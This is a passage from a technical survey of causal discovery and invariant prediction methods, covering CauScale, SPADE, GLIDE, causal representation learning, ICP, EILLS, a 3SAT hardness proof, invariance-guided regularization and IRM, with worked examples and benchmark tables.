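|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Neural network | 89.0% | 86.0% | 79.7% | 71.8% |
| Sigmoid (new) | 84.4% | 76.4% | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Polynomial (new) | 50.3% | 45.3% | 18.9% | 28.7% |

Inferring a causal graph took about 0.04 seconds with 100 variables and 0.83 seconds with 1,000. NOTEARS took about three hours with 1,000 variables and was much less accurate.

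The results on linear data are impressive, but accuracy falls steeply when the equations are unfamiliar. For polynomial equations and 1,000 variables, ranking pairs by plain correlation scored 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for CauScale. CauScale's graph needed an average of 3,985 corrections to match the true one, while an empty graph would have needed only 2,000, one for each arrow in the true graph. These averages come from five graphs, and the results varied widely between them.

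A predicted graph can score well and still lead to many wrong causal conclusions, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to find a variable's parents. Peng and colleagues also calculate the share of causal effects that a user would get wrong by adjusting for the predicted parents. With 100 variables, this share was 8% for linear equations, 37% for neural networks, 50% for sigmoids and 63% for polynomials.

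No theorem guarantees that CauScale's output approaches the true graph as the data grow. Its network learns whatever distinguishes the graphs in its simulations, which may include regularities that real data lack. For example, the noise variances in the synthetic training data differ by at most a factor of two, close to the equal variances that make linear models identifiable. CauScale standardizes its inputs, but the leftover covariance pattern that Reisach and colleagues describe may still help it. It also does not enforce acyclicity, partly because that takes a lot of computation, so a user may have to delete arrows to break cycles.

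### Accuracy and run time up to 1,600 variables

*Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (Suhr, Xu and Vreeken, October 2026) compares CauScale with three other families of methods. It uses additive-noise models, in which each variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus independent noise. Such models are usually identifiable from observational data alone. The main exception among additive-noise models is the linear one with normal noise. For example, suppose X causes Y through Y = X² + e, where X is symmetric around zero and the noise e is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the best prediction of X from Y is always zero, so the error is X itself, which spreads out as Y grows and is therefore not independent of Y.

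The four families keep different parts of the theory:

- Combinatorial methods search over graphs or causal orders with a score. TOPIC builds the order one variable at a time and fits a nonlinear regression for each candidate set of parents. Scores of this kind can identify the true graph with unlimited data and a correct model, but a greedy search may not find it.
- Differentiable methods extend NOTEARS to nonlinear functions. SDCD replaces the cubic constraint with one whose cost grows quadratically. Like NOTEARS, it can stop at a wrong graph, and Peng and colleagues found cycles in every graph that it returned for 1,000 variables.
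- Score-matching methods, such as DAS, use derivatives of the logarithm of the data's density. If the noise is normal and a variable has no effects, its second derivative is constant, so one can find such a variable, remove it and repeat. This recovers the causal order if the derivatives are exact, but estimating them becomes difficult with many variables.
- Amortized methods, such as CauScale, rely on their training simulations instead of a recovery theorem.

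In the main experiment, Suhr and colleagues drew five random graphs at each size from 25 to 1,600 variables, with an average of three neighbors per variable. Each dataset had 2,500 data points and normal noise, and they standardized every variable. They used default settings for the existing methods where possible and stopped any run after 24 hours. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the method finds).

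TOPIC was accurate but slow, and SPADE is a faster version of it. TOPIC's regressions repeatedly process the same data for overlapping sets of parents. SPADE represents each variable by a fixed set of smooth curves and calculates all the products between these curves once. To score a set of parents, it looks up the relevant products and solves a small system of equations. If each variable has few parents, this reduces the computation for N data points and d variables from the order of Nd³ to Nd² + d³. The table gives F1 scores and run times, and its SPADE results are for the version that assumes normal noise.

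| Method | 25 variables | 100 variables | 800 variables | 1,600 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 0.79 (0.2 s) | 0.78 (2 s) | 0.76 (99 s) | 0.76 (7 min) |
| TOPIC | 0.73 (39 s) | 0.73 (11 min) | 0.69 (12.6 h) | over 24 h |
| SDCD | 0.57 (2.7 min) | 0.62 (2.8 min) | 0.59 (2.3 min) | 0.59 (3.9 min) |
| CauScale | 0.50 (10 s) | 0.66 (7 s) | 0.48 (12 s) | 0.40 (26 s) |
| DAS | 0.67 (2.1 min) | 0.51 (18 min) | 0.34 (13.1 h) | no result |
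| NOTEARS (nonlinear) | 0.63 (8.6 min) | 0.57 (2.9 h) | no result | no result |

At 1,600 variables, 99% of the arrows SPADE reports are correct, but it finds only 62% of the true ones (its recall), a gap that a combined measure such as the F1 score obscures. If it missed arrows independently of one another, it would find both parents of a two-parent variable only about 38% of the time. With 100 variables, increasing the data from 2,500 to 80,000 points raises its recall from 64% to 92% and its F1 score from 0.78 to 0.93.

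CauScale, by contrast, gets worse with more data. With 100 variables, its F1 score falls from 0.66 at 2,500 data points to 0.57 at 10,000, and it runs out of memory at 20,000. Peng and colleagues had also found that the network trained on these synthetic data performed best with 2,000 data points. This is a practical drawback of lacking a consistency theorem, since a method with one should eventually improve as data accumulate.

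SDCD improves only slightly with more data, and Suhr and colleagues investigated why. At various points in training, they froze the functions learned by three differentiable methods and used them to score the true graph against 1,000 graphs built from random causal orders. None of the methods reliably ranked the true graph first, even though most random orders are far from the true one. An ordinary spline regression, refitted for each graph, consistently ranked it first. This suggests that the learned functions adapt to the optimizer's current graph, which makes it hard for the optimizer to move away from a wrong one.

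These results show that a well-designed discrete search can still beat continuous optimization. But SPADE is Suhr and colleagues' own method, and the simulations satisfy its main assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes. They claim no recovery theorem for it and describe their findings as patterns in these benchmarks. They also tested it on 10,000 data points with 23 variables from a light tunnel, a physical device with a known causal graph. The SPADE version that allows for other kinds of noise had the highest F1 score, but it reached only 0.50, compared with 0.49 for SDCD and 0.27 for CauScale.

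### Looking for invariance in resampled data

*Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses invariance to speed up causal discovery. Its method, GLIDE, needs only observational data. GLIDE draws subsamples in which the variables without parents have different distributions. The distribution of any other variable given its true parents should stay the same across these subsamples, so GLIDE looks for a set of candidate parents for which it does.

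GLIDE avoids testing every set by first finding each variable's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents). It then tests only certain groups within the blanket. If the graph is sparse enough, the total computation grows with the square of the number of variables. Nguyen and colleagues report that GLIDE runs up to 25 times faster than competing methods.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, only the true parents among the candidates pass the test. One condition is that none of the other parents of a variable's children is a source variable. Another is that the subsamples vary the true source variables, which GLIDE has to find by an approximate search. The second condition matters because resampling creates no new information about the direction of causation. In the chain X1 → Y → X2, choosing data points by their value of X1 leaves the distribution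 of Y given X1 unchanged, and choosing them by X2 likewise leaves the distribution of Y given X2 unchanged. The test therefore makes whichever of the two we take as the source the parent of Y. If the variables are normally distributed, we still need a real second environment or outside knowledge to tell which is right.

### When nobody has measured the causes

All these methods start from a table whose columns are the variables of interest. For a photograph of an animal, the columns would be pixels, which do not cause one another. Their causes are things like the animal's shape, the background and the light. These are latent variables, which affect the data but have no columns of their own. We can write an image as x = f(z), where z contains the latent variables and f, an unknown function called the mixing function, turns them into pixels. A method has to recover the latent variables from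 x before it can find causal relations among them.

The simplest version of this problem assumes that the latent variables are independent. Recovering them is then called independent component analysis, or nonlinear independent component analysis if f can be nonlinear. The nonlinear problem has no unique solution without further information, even with just two normal latent variables.

Let z1 and z2 be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

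- u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2
- u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

Both new variables have variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. For any mixing function f, we can define a second one that rotates u1 and u2 back to z1 and z2 and then applies f. It produces the same images with the same probabilities, so we can't determine from any number of images whether the latent variables are z1 and z2 or u1 and u2. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle.

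Non-normal variables do not solve the problem if f can be any smooth invertible function. We can convert each variable to a normal one by matching percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert back. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each is a mixture of the old ones.

This ambiguity defeats the purpose of finding the causes. If z1 describes the cow's shape and z2 the background, a classifier that uses only u1 still depends on the background. It will fail when the background changes, even though it may appear to use a single clean feature.

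### What environments add

Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables and the causal graph among them by using further information, often from several environments or from interventions on the latent variables. Suppose a second environment has more varied backgrounds, so that z2 has variance 4 while z1 keeps variance 1. The true latent variables are still independent, but the rotated pair, u1 and u2, now has covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and is no longer independent. Assuming that the latent variables are independent in both environments therefore rules out the 45-degree rotation.

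Ruling out every alternative takes more environments, especially if the latent variables also affect one another. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, prove a theorem for m latent variables with an unknown causal graph and no hidden common causes. It assumes the following:

- The mixing function f is smooth and invertible, and otherwise unknown.
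- One environment has no interventions.
- There are two further sets of m environments. Each set contains one environment for every latent variable, with a hard intervention on that variable alone. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and draws it from a new distribution.
- For each latent variable, the original distribution given its causes and the two new distributions all differ. More precisely, for any two of them, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities has a nonzero slope almost everywhere.

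Under these assumptions, the data determine the causal graph up to renaming the variables, and each latent variable up to an invertible function of that variable alone. The theorem uses 2m + 1 environments for m latent variables, or 11 for five variables and 201 for a hundred. It doesn't require knowing which latent variable each environment targets, or which two environments target the same one.

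The reason is easiest to see if we know that two environments target the same variable, z1. Let its density be q in the first environment and r in the second. The density of an image is the product of the densities of the latent variables given their causes, multiplied by a factor that depends on how f stretches space. Only the density of z1 differs between the two environments, so everything else cancels when we divide one image density by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is log q(z1) − log r(z1), which depends on z1 alone. If q and r are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 respectively, this logarithm equals 1/2 − z1, so we can calculate z1 for every image without knowing f.

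The calculation needs the exact ratio of two image densities, which is hard to estimate from a finite set of images. The experiments by Varıcı and colleagues use simulated systems and recover fewer than ten latent variables. SPADE can handle 1,600 measured variables, but the two problems are not directly comparable.

Photographs from different sources rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Two hospitals may differ in their scanners, patients and procedures at once, and there may be no environment where only one of these changes. The mixing function may also not be invertible. For example, if a cow hides a calf, a model cannot recover the calf's position from the image.

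Text violates the assumption about f more directly. A continuous latent variable, such as the strength of a writer's opinion, has infinitely many possible values, but there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Some different values must therefore produce the same text, so no method can recover the exact value from it. A guarantee for text would need other assumptions, for example that the latent variables have only a few possible values.

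## Is it easier to find only the causes of the variable being predicted?

Predicting a label from its causal parents does not require the rest of the causal graph. In the garden example, we need to know that the sprinkler and the rain cause wet pavement, but not whether the season affects the sprinkler. Finding only the parents takes fewer assumptions than recovering the whole graph, and data from several environments make a simple statistical guarantee possible, but the computation is still intractable in the worst case. The methods below all need a table of measured variables, so they do not handle raw pixels or text.

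### Testing every subset

Peters and colleagues turned the stability of causal relations into a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). If no environment changes the equation for Y, and Y has no hidden common cause with its parents, then a set of variables whose relation to Y differs between environments cannot be the complete set of parents. ICP has two steps:

1. Take every subset of the d available variables, including the empty one, and test whether the relation between Y and that subset is the same in all environments. Reject the subset if the test finds a difference at a significance level α, such as 5%.
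2. Return the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable that ICP returns is a causal parent of Y. ICP returns the variables that belong to every subset its test accepts. The true set of parents is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts it, every returned variable belongs to it.

The guarantee holds without correcting for the number of tests, because it only requires that the test accept the true set of parents. If it does, a mistake about another subset cannot add a false cause and can only change how many of the true causes ICP finds. For example, if there are too few data to detect that a subset is unstable, ICP accepts that subset and may return fewer variables.

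ICP also doesn't assume faithfulness. When two effects cancel, the PC algorithm can report a false cause, but ICP at worst misses a true one. The user doesn't have to know which variables differ between the environments. Merging two environments keeps the guarantee, though it may hide a useful difference. The user can also split a single dataset into environments, for example by year, as long as Y doesn't affect the variable used for the split. Splitting by an effect of Y loses the guarantee, because it can make the true parents look unstable.

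The guarantee depends on a valid test, and Shah and Peters showed that no useful test works for every distribution. Peters and colleagues mostly assume linear equations with normal noise. The faster of their two tests fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

### When the answer is empty

The running example shows what ICP can and cannot find. In it, Y = X1 + e and X2 = sY + h, with s = 1 in the first environment and s = 2 in the second. The table gives the best linear weights for each subset and the variance of the prediction error. The last column is for a different second environment, where the variance of X1 also rises from 1 to 4.

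| Variables used | First environment (s = 1) | Second environment (s = 2) | Second environment (s = 2, X1 more variable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 2 | error 5 |
| X1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 |
| X2 | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.44, error 0.22 | weight 0.48, error 0.24 |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.2 and 0.4, error 0.2 | weights 0.2 and 0.4, error 0.2 |

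If only s changes, the subset {X1} is invariant, but so is the empty subset, because Y has the same distribution in both environments. These two subsets have no variable in common, so ICP returns no variables. If the variance of X1 also increases, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, so ICP rejects the empty subset and returns X1.

ICP is right to return no variables for the first pair of environments if the aim is to avoid false causal claims. A change in an effect of Y can show that the effect is not a parent of Y, but it is not evidence that any other variable is. ICP also reports a confidence set for the causal weights, which combines the sets from all accepted subsets and has coverage of at least 1 − 2α. Here it includes both zero and values near 1 for the weight of X1, so the user can see that X1 may or may not be a parent. But someone who needs a predictor gets only the constant guess.

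Peters and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varies more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, which rules out the empty subset. Once they condition on the activity of a second gene, the difference is no longer significant. ICP therefore returns the second gene, or nothing if it also accepts a subset without that gene.

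Several kinds of intervention guarantee that ICP finds all the parents, given unlimited data from a linear model with normal noise. One is to run a separate experiment for each variable except Y, fixing that variable at a value other than its usual mean. Another is to randomly rescale the noise of all these variables at once in a single second environment. In some graphs, intervening on one parent that causes none of the other parents is enough.

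ICP can miss the parents of Y even when the experimenter intervenes on all of them, because their effects can cancel. Suppose Y = A + B + e and B = −A + u, where A and u have the same distribution, with mean zero. Without intervention, Y equals u + e. Fixing A at zero leaves Y equal to u + e, and fixing B at zero makes it A + e. Y has the same distribution in all three settings, so ICP accepts the empty subset and finds neither parent. ICP's guarantee excludes these experiments because they fix A and B at their usual means.

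### A billion tests for 30 variables

There are 2^d subsets of d variables. With 30 variables, that is about 1.07 billion subsets, and a computer testing a million per second would finish in 18 minutes. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 × 10^30, and the same computer would need about 4 × 10^16 years.

ICP can often stop early, but mainly when its answer is empty. Once it accepts the empty subset, or several subsets with no variable in common, the answer must be empty. A nonempty answer generally requires testing all the subsets.

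Peters and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the search. If we assume that Y has at most three parents, 100 variables give only 166,751 subsets to test. We can also run a sparse regression on the pooled data first and keep only the variables with nonzero weights. If this screening keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the final guarantee falls only to 1 − 2α.

However, screening can discard a cause if an effect of Y predicts Y much better than the cause does. In the running example, the weight of X1 in a regression of Y on both variables is 1/(1 + s²). If s is near 10 in every environment, the weight is about 0.01, and screening may drop X1, the only parent of Y.

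Hidden common causes make the search even harder. Peters and colleagues describe a version of ICP that allows them as long as they do not differ between environments. This version looks for weights that give the prediction error the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression cannot find these weights, so each of the 2^d tests requires its own difficult search.

### Choosing the invariant set that predicts best

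In the first pair of environments, ICP accepts both the empty subset and {X1}, although {X1} has half the prediction error. A method that is meant for prediction can use this difference. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, propose an estimator called EILLS that looks for weights that are both accurate and invariant. It minimizes

average squared error + γ × instability penalty,

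where the user chooses γ. For every variable with a nonzero weight, EILLS calculates the covariance between that variable and the prediction error in each environment. The penalty adds up the squares of these covariances and averages the totals over the environments.

The penalty works because the error of a best linear predictor is uncorrelated with each variable it uses. A penalty of zero therefore means the same weights are best for that subset of variables in every environment. The constant guess also has a penalty of zero, but its squared error is high, so EILLS selects it only if no better invariant predictor exists.

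For s = 1 and s = 2, the lowest value that each subset can reach is:

| Variables used | γ = 0 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 1.51 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.4 | 1.09 |

With γ = 0, EILLS is ordinary least squares on the pooled data and gives both variables a weight of 0.4. Once γ exceeds about 4.3, it uses only X1, with the correct weight of 1. So EILLS finds the cause from the same two environments for which ICP returns nothing.

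This requires that every subset containing a misleading variable have different best weights in at least two environments. A variable is misleading if, on average over the environments, it is correlated with the noise in the equation for Y, as X2 is. Fan and colleagues show that a method that uses only linear relations between the variables cannot work under a weaker identification condition.

The condition can fail by coincidence even if s changes. At s = 1/2 and s = 1, the slope of Y on X2 is 2/3 in both environments. Predicting from X2 alone then gives an average error of 1, the same as predicting from X1 alone, so EILLS cannot choose between them. ICP can reject X2 because the error variance changes from 4/3 to 2/3, but it still returns no variables because it accepts the empty subset.

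Fan and colleagues describe their condition as weaker than the one ICP needs to recover the true weights. This is true when only s changes, but not in every case. Suppose s = 1 in both environments and they differ only in the variance of X1, which rises to 4. ICP accepts {X1} and {X1, X2} and rejects the other two subsets, so it correctly returns X1. EILLS uses both variables, because their weights are both 0.5 in each environment and together they give half the error of X1 alone. This predicts better than X1 alone if s stays at 1, but can predict much worse if s changes.

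According to Gu and colleagues, ICP with unlimited data returns only parents of Y, but it may miss some and easily returns nothing if there are too few interventions. EILLS returns all the parents but may also keep other variables from the Markov blanket of Y, such as effects whose equations never changed in training.

### Little data, but still an exhaustive search

EILLS uses data efficiently. With d variables and n data points from each of M environments, the error in its weights is at most of the order of √(d/(nM)) + d/n, if the causes have reasonably large weights and γ does not have to be very large. When n is greater than dM, the first term is larger and matches the best possible rate for ordinary regression on the same amount of data. Two environments can be enough, regardless of the number of variables.

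Removing every misleading variable takes more data if some are only weakly correlated with the noise. But those variables do little harm, and Fan and colleagues prove that the weights are still close to the causal ones when EILLS fails to remove such variables.

The more similar the environments are, the larger γ must be. In models like the running example, the required γ grows roughly as the square of (s1 + s2)/(s1 − s2), where s1 and s2 are the two values of s. This square is 9 for the values 1 and 2, but 441 for 1 and 1.1. A larger γ requires more data. For the cows and camels, Fan and colleagues expect a moderate γ to suffice if 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground in one environment and 60% in the other, but not if the shares are 90% and 89%.

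In practice, nobody knows the required γ or can confirm the identification condition. ICP avoids this problem because its guarantee against false causes holds even when the environments are too similar to identify any causes.

EILLS also requires the search through subsets. Its penalty includes a variable only if that variable's weight is nonzero, so the function to minimize jumps whenever a variable enters or leaves. The theorems apply to the exact minimum, and the number of steps needed to find it with certainty grows exponentially with d. Fan and colleagues also use a smooth random approximation of the yes-or-no choice to include each variable, so that they can use gradient descent. They report simulations with 70 variables, but Gu and colleagues note that this procedure isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

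### A logic puzzle inside two covariance matrices

Finding only the causes of the variable being predicted is NP-hard, as is learning a whole causal graph. Gu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can replace the exhaustive search in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

They study a simplified problem with two environments. The input is the exact covariance of every pair of variables, including Y, so there is no sampling error. The algorithm only has to decide whether any subset of the other variables has the same best linear weights for predicting Y in both environments, with at least one nonzero weight.

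The proof translates 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic puzzle, into this question. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "p is true, or q is true, or r is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

A clause involves three truth values, which we assume belong to different puzzle variables, so they can combine in eight ways. Exactly one of these combinations violates the clause. Gu and colleagues create one column of data for each of the other seven, and add one extra column for the whole puzzle. A puzzle with k clauses therefore gives d = 7k + 1 columns.

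In the first environment, the columns are uncorrelated with one another, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with Y. Regressing Y on any subset of the columns therefore gives each column in it a weight of 1, so a subset can be invariant only if its weights are also all 1 in the second environment.

The second environment contains the puzzle:

- Each column has variance 5d.
- Two ordinary columns have covariance 1 if they contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. They contradict each other if they belong to the same clause or assign different truth values to the same puzzle variable.
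- The extra column has covariance 1/2 with every other column.
- The covariance with Y is 5d + 1/2 for each ordinary column and 5d + k/2 for the extra one.

Weights of 1 are best if, for each column in the subset, the column's variance plus its covariances with the other columns in the subset equals its covariance with Y.

For an ordinary column, the sum is 5d, plus the number of columns in the subset that contradict it, plus 1/2 if the subset includes the extra column. This sum must equal 5d + 1/2. Since the number of contradictions is a whole number, the subset must include the extra column and no column that contradicts this one. For the extra column, the sum is 5d plus half the number of ordinary columns in the subset, and it must equal 5d + k/2, so the subset must contain exactly k ordinary columns.

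These k columns do not contradict one another, so each comes from a different clause, and every clause has exactly one. Together they give a consistent set of truth values that satisfies the puzzle. Conversely, every solution of the puzzle determines an invariant subset in the same way.

For the two clauses "p or q or r" and "not p, or q, or t", k = 2, d = 15 and 5d = 75. Suppose the selected subset consists of the column "p true, q false, r false" for the first clause, the column "p true, q false, t true" for the second, and the extra column. Each ordinary column gives 75 + 0 + 1/2 = 75.5, and the extra column gives 75 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 76, as required. If the second column is replaced with "p false, q false, t false", which also satisfies the second clause but conflicts with the first column on p, the sum for each ordinary column is 76.5, so the subset is not invariant.

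Constructing the two matrices takes little time. A fast algorithm for detecting invariant subsets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly too.

### Why simpler versions remain hard

Deciding whether an invariant subset exists is hard even if there can be only one. The translation from 3SAT produces exactly as many invariant subsets as the puzzle has solutions, and 3SAT remains hard even if we know in advance that there is at most one solution, although the proof of this uses a randomized translation. The problem also remains hard when the identification condition of EILLS holds, so a task can be easy in terms of data and still be intractable to compute.

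The problem stays hard under several other natural restrictions. One is that all the variables are uncorrelated in one of the environments, which is already true in the construction. Gu and colleagues also prove hardness when each variable is correlated with only a small, fixed number of others. The problem remains hard under the stricter kind of invariance that ICP tests, which requires the error variance to stay the same as well as the weights.

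Finding an approximate answer can be just as hard, though one would be enough for many purposes. Suppose an algorithm produced predictions close to those of some invariant subset whenever one exists, with a mean squared difference below 1/(20d) of the mean square of Y. Rounding its weights to 0 or 1 would then give a solution to the puzzle. A more elaborate construction extends this result to differences of order 1/d^c for any fixed c > 0, however small. Gu and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for an error that does not shrink as d grows.

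Ordinary regression is easier in this respect. Choosing the few variables that give the best fit is also NP-hard, but the lasso finds good predictions quickly by penalizing the sum of the absolute weights instead of the number of variables. Its predictions improve with more data, even if it selects some wrong variables. More data cannot remove the difficulty of invariant prediction, because the problem is hard even when the covariances are known exactly.

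The theorem is about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how hard the problem is on typical data, or at how many variables the computation becomes too slow. The covariances in the proof encode a 3SAT logic puzzle, and there is no reason to expect the same of hospital records. Modern programs also solve many large 3SAT puzzles that come up in practice, although they fail on some puzzles.

The proof also relies on invariant subsets whose size grows with the number of columns. For a puzzle with k clauses, these subsets contain k + 1 of the 7k + 1 columns, or 101 of 701 when k = 100. If Y has at most three parents, checking all subsets of up to three variables takes polynomial time, and the theorem does not apply. Limiting Y to three parents is a strong assumption for a disease with many small causes, but a reasonable one for some engineered systems.

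### When one variable at a time is enough

The search is much shorter if the causes of Y are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Suppose Y = 2A + B + e, where A and B are uncorrelated. Regressing Y on A alone gives a slope of 2, because B and e only add noise. The slope stays at 2 if the variance of A or B changes. If Y is instead regressed on one of its effects that meets the identification condition, the slope varies between environments. One can therefore regress Y on each of the d variables separately in each environment and keep the variables whose slopes stay the same. With 100 variables, this takes 100 regressions per environment instead of 10^30.

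Some variables that are not causes may also pass, such as one that is unrelated to Y and has a slope of zero everywhere. They do little damage, because a final regression on all the remaining variables gives them weights near zero.

The shortcut fails if the correlation between the causes differs between environments. Suppose A and B both have variance 1, with a correlation of 0 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The slope on A alone is then 2 in the first environment and 2.5 in the second, so the procedure discards A, a true cause. A regression on A and B together gives weights of 2 and 1 in both environments, but we have to test pairs to find this out.

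### Choosing how much to compute

Gu and colleagues build an estimator that allows the user to decide how large a subset to test. They call it invariance-guided regularization, and it works in three steps:

1. For every subset of at most k variables, measure its instability, which is the typical difference between the best prediction in a single environment and the best prediction for the pooled data.
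2. Give each variable the lowest instability of any tested subset that contains it.
3. Minimize half the average squared error plus γ times a penalty. The penalty multiplies the absolute weight of each variable by its instability and adds up the results.

The last step is a lasso with a different penalty for each variable, which standard software solves quickly. Most of the computation is in the first step, and the amount depends on k. For 100 variables, there are 100 subsets to test if k = 1, 5,050 if k = 2 and 166,750 if k = 3.

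A variable that belongs to at least one invariant subset of k or fewer variables has no penalty. If this is true of every cause and the identification condition of EILLS holds, the estimator equals the causal predictor for large enough γ. The first requirement always holds when k is at least the number of causes, but the search is exponential again if that number can grow with d. A small k can be enough if the causes form small groups that are uncorrelated with one another. It can also be enough if the environments don't change any direct or indirect cause of Y, a case where ICP returns nothing.

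The running example with s = 1 and s = 2 is of this kind, and k = 1 is enough. The instability is zero for X1 and about 0.24 for X2. Gu and colleagues first scale each variable to have a pooled variance of 1, but the weights below are for the original variables. At γ = 0, the estimator is the pooled regression, which gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.4 each. As γ rises, the weight of X2 falls linearly and the weight of X1 increases. At a γ of about 1.3, the weights are 0.7 for X1 and 0.2 for X2. From about 2.6 onward, they are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, which is the causal predictor.

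The intermediate predictor is useful if we expect the shortcut to weaken but not reverse. The table gives the expected squared error for several test values of s.

| Test value of s | Pooled regression | Intermediate predictor | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.12 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1 |

At s = 0.5, the intermediate predictor has a lower error than either of the others. At other values of s it is a compromise, with a much lower error than pooled regression when s is negative.

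Gu and colleagues also show which shifts each γ protects against. For a given γ, they consider all distributions in which each input's covariance with Y differs from its pooled value by at most γ times that input's instability, while the covariances among the inputs stay the same. The estimator has the best worst-case performance over this set, measured by how much it improves on a guess of zero. This result holds even if the causal assumptions are false. But it doesn't cover changes in relations that were stable in training, because the set allows larger shifts only for inputs that were less stable. Anchor regression also protects against shifts of a chosen strength, but it relies on more specific assumptions about how they arise.

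### Stock returns and weather

Gu and colleagues tested the estimator with k = 2 on two real datasets. For both, they chose γ using a separate validation period, so the strength of the protection depended on a shift they had already observed.

The first dataset contains the daily returns of 100 large American companies over 800 days, beginning in August 2018. The task was to predict one real-estate company's return from the other companies' returns on the same day and all the companies' returns on the day before. Because the inputs include same-day returns, an investor could not use the result as a forecast. The training environments were days 1–100 and 101–200, and the four test periods came after day 400. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a predictor explains, for the worst test period, averaged over 100 repetitions with random subsamples of the training data. A negative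 R² means that the predictor did worse than always guessing zero.

| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularization | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| PCMCI+ (causal discovery for time series) | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression with a lasso penalty | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

Causal Dantzig and DRIG are linear methods that, like anchor regression, use differences between environments. Only invariance-guided regularization had a positive average for both companies, but it explained just 13% and 5% of the variation in the worst period. The evidence covers only these two companies, which Gu and colleagues selected from one sector.

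The second dataset contains daily weather records, and the four tasks were to predict air temperature, upward solar radiation under clear skies, surface pressure and sea-level pressure. The inputs were the values in 60 regions over the previous seven days. The training environments were the years 1950 and 2000, with 2010 for validation and 2020 for the test. Invariance-guided regularization had the lowest average error in all four tasks, between 2.5% and 3.4% below anchor regression, which came second each time. An ordinary lasso was almost as good as anchor regression. The advantage over anchor regression was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions in every task, and there was only one test year.

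Neither dataset has a known causal graph, so the experiments can show that the predictions were more stable than those of the other methods, but not that the variables with the largest weights are causes.

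## What does invariant risk minimization give up in exchange for scale?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) lets a neural network build its own features, so it can be used on raw pixels, where subset search does not work. It adds a penalty to the training loss if the relation between those features and the label seems to differ between environments. A training step takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. But the penalty checks much less than a subset search does, and the proofs that it leads to an invariant predictor mostly cover linear models with many environments.

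### From a two-level problem to a penalty

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it. The aim is a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. If R_e is the risk in environment e, IRM solves

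minimize the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

For squared error, the constraint requires inputs with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. A representation that encodes the background of a photograph violates it, because a photograph with a grass background is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other.

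Each constraint is itself a minimization, so every change to Φ would require refitting the best classifier in every environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this two-level problem generally infeasible. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in three steps.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, can be discontinuous at the right answer. In the running example (Y = X1 + e and X2 = sY + h), take X1 and cX2 as the two features and give them weights of 1 and 0. At s = 1, the best weights are 1/2 and 1/(2c), so the penalty is 1/4 + 1/(4c²). It grows without limit as c approaches zero but drops to zero at c = 0, where the shortcut disappears from the features. An optimizer that follows the slope of the penalty would therefore move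 away from the right answer.

The second step penalizes the squared slope of the risk instead. The slope is zero at the best classifier, because a small change to any weight there leaves the risk almost unchanged. In the same example, this penalty is proportional to c², so it falls smoothly to zero as c does.

The last step fixes the classifier. Halving every feature and doubling every weight leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the slopes, so an optimizer could shrink the penalty without improving anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore set w to a single multiplier, fixed at 1, and let Φ become the whole predictor f. They prove that nothing is lost by this if everything is linear and the loss is convex. The result, called IRMv1, is

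minimize the sum over environments of R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(m·f) with respect to m, at m = 1)²,

where the user chooses λ. The penalty is zero if slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. For squared error, this means that the product of the prediction and its error, f·(Y − f), averages zero in each environment.

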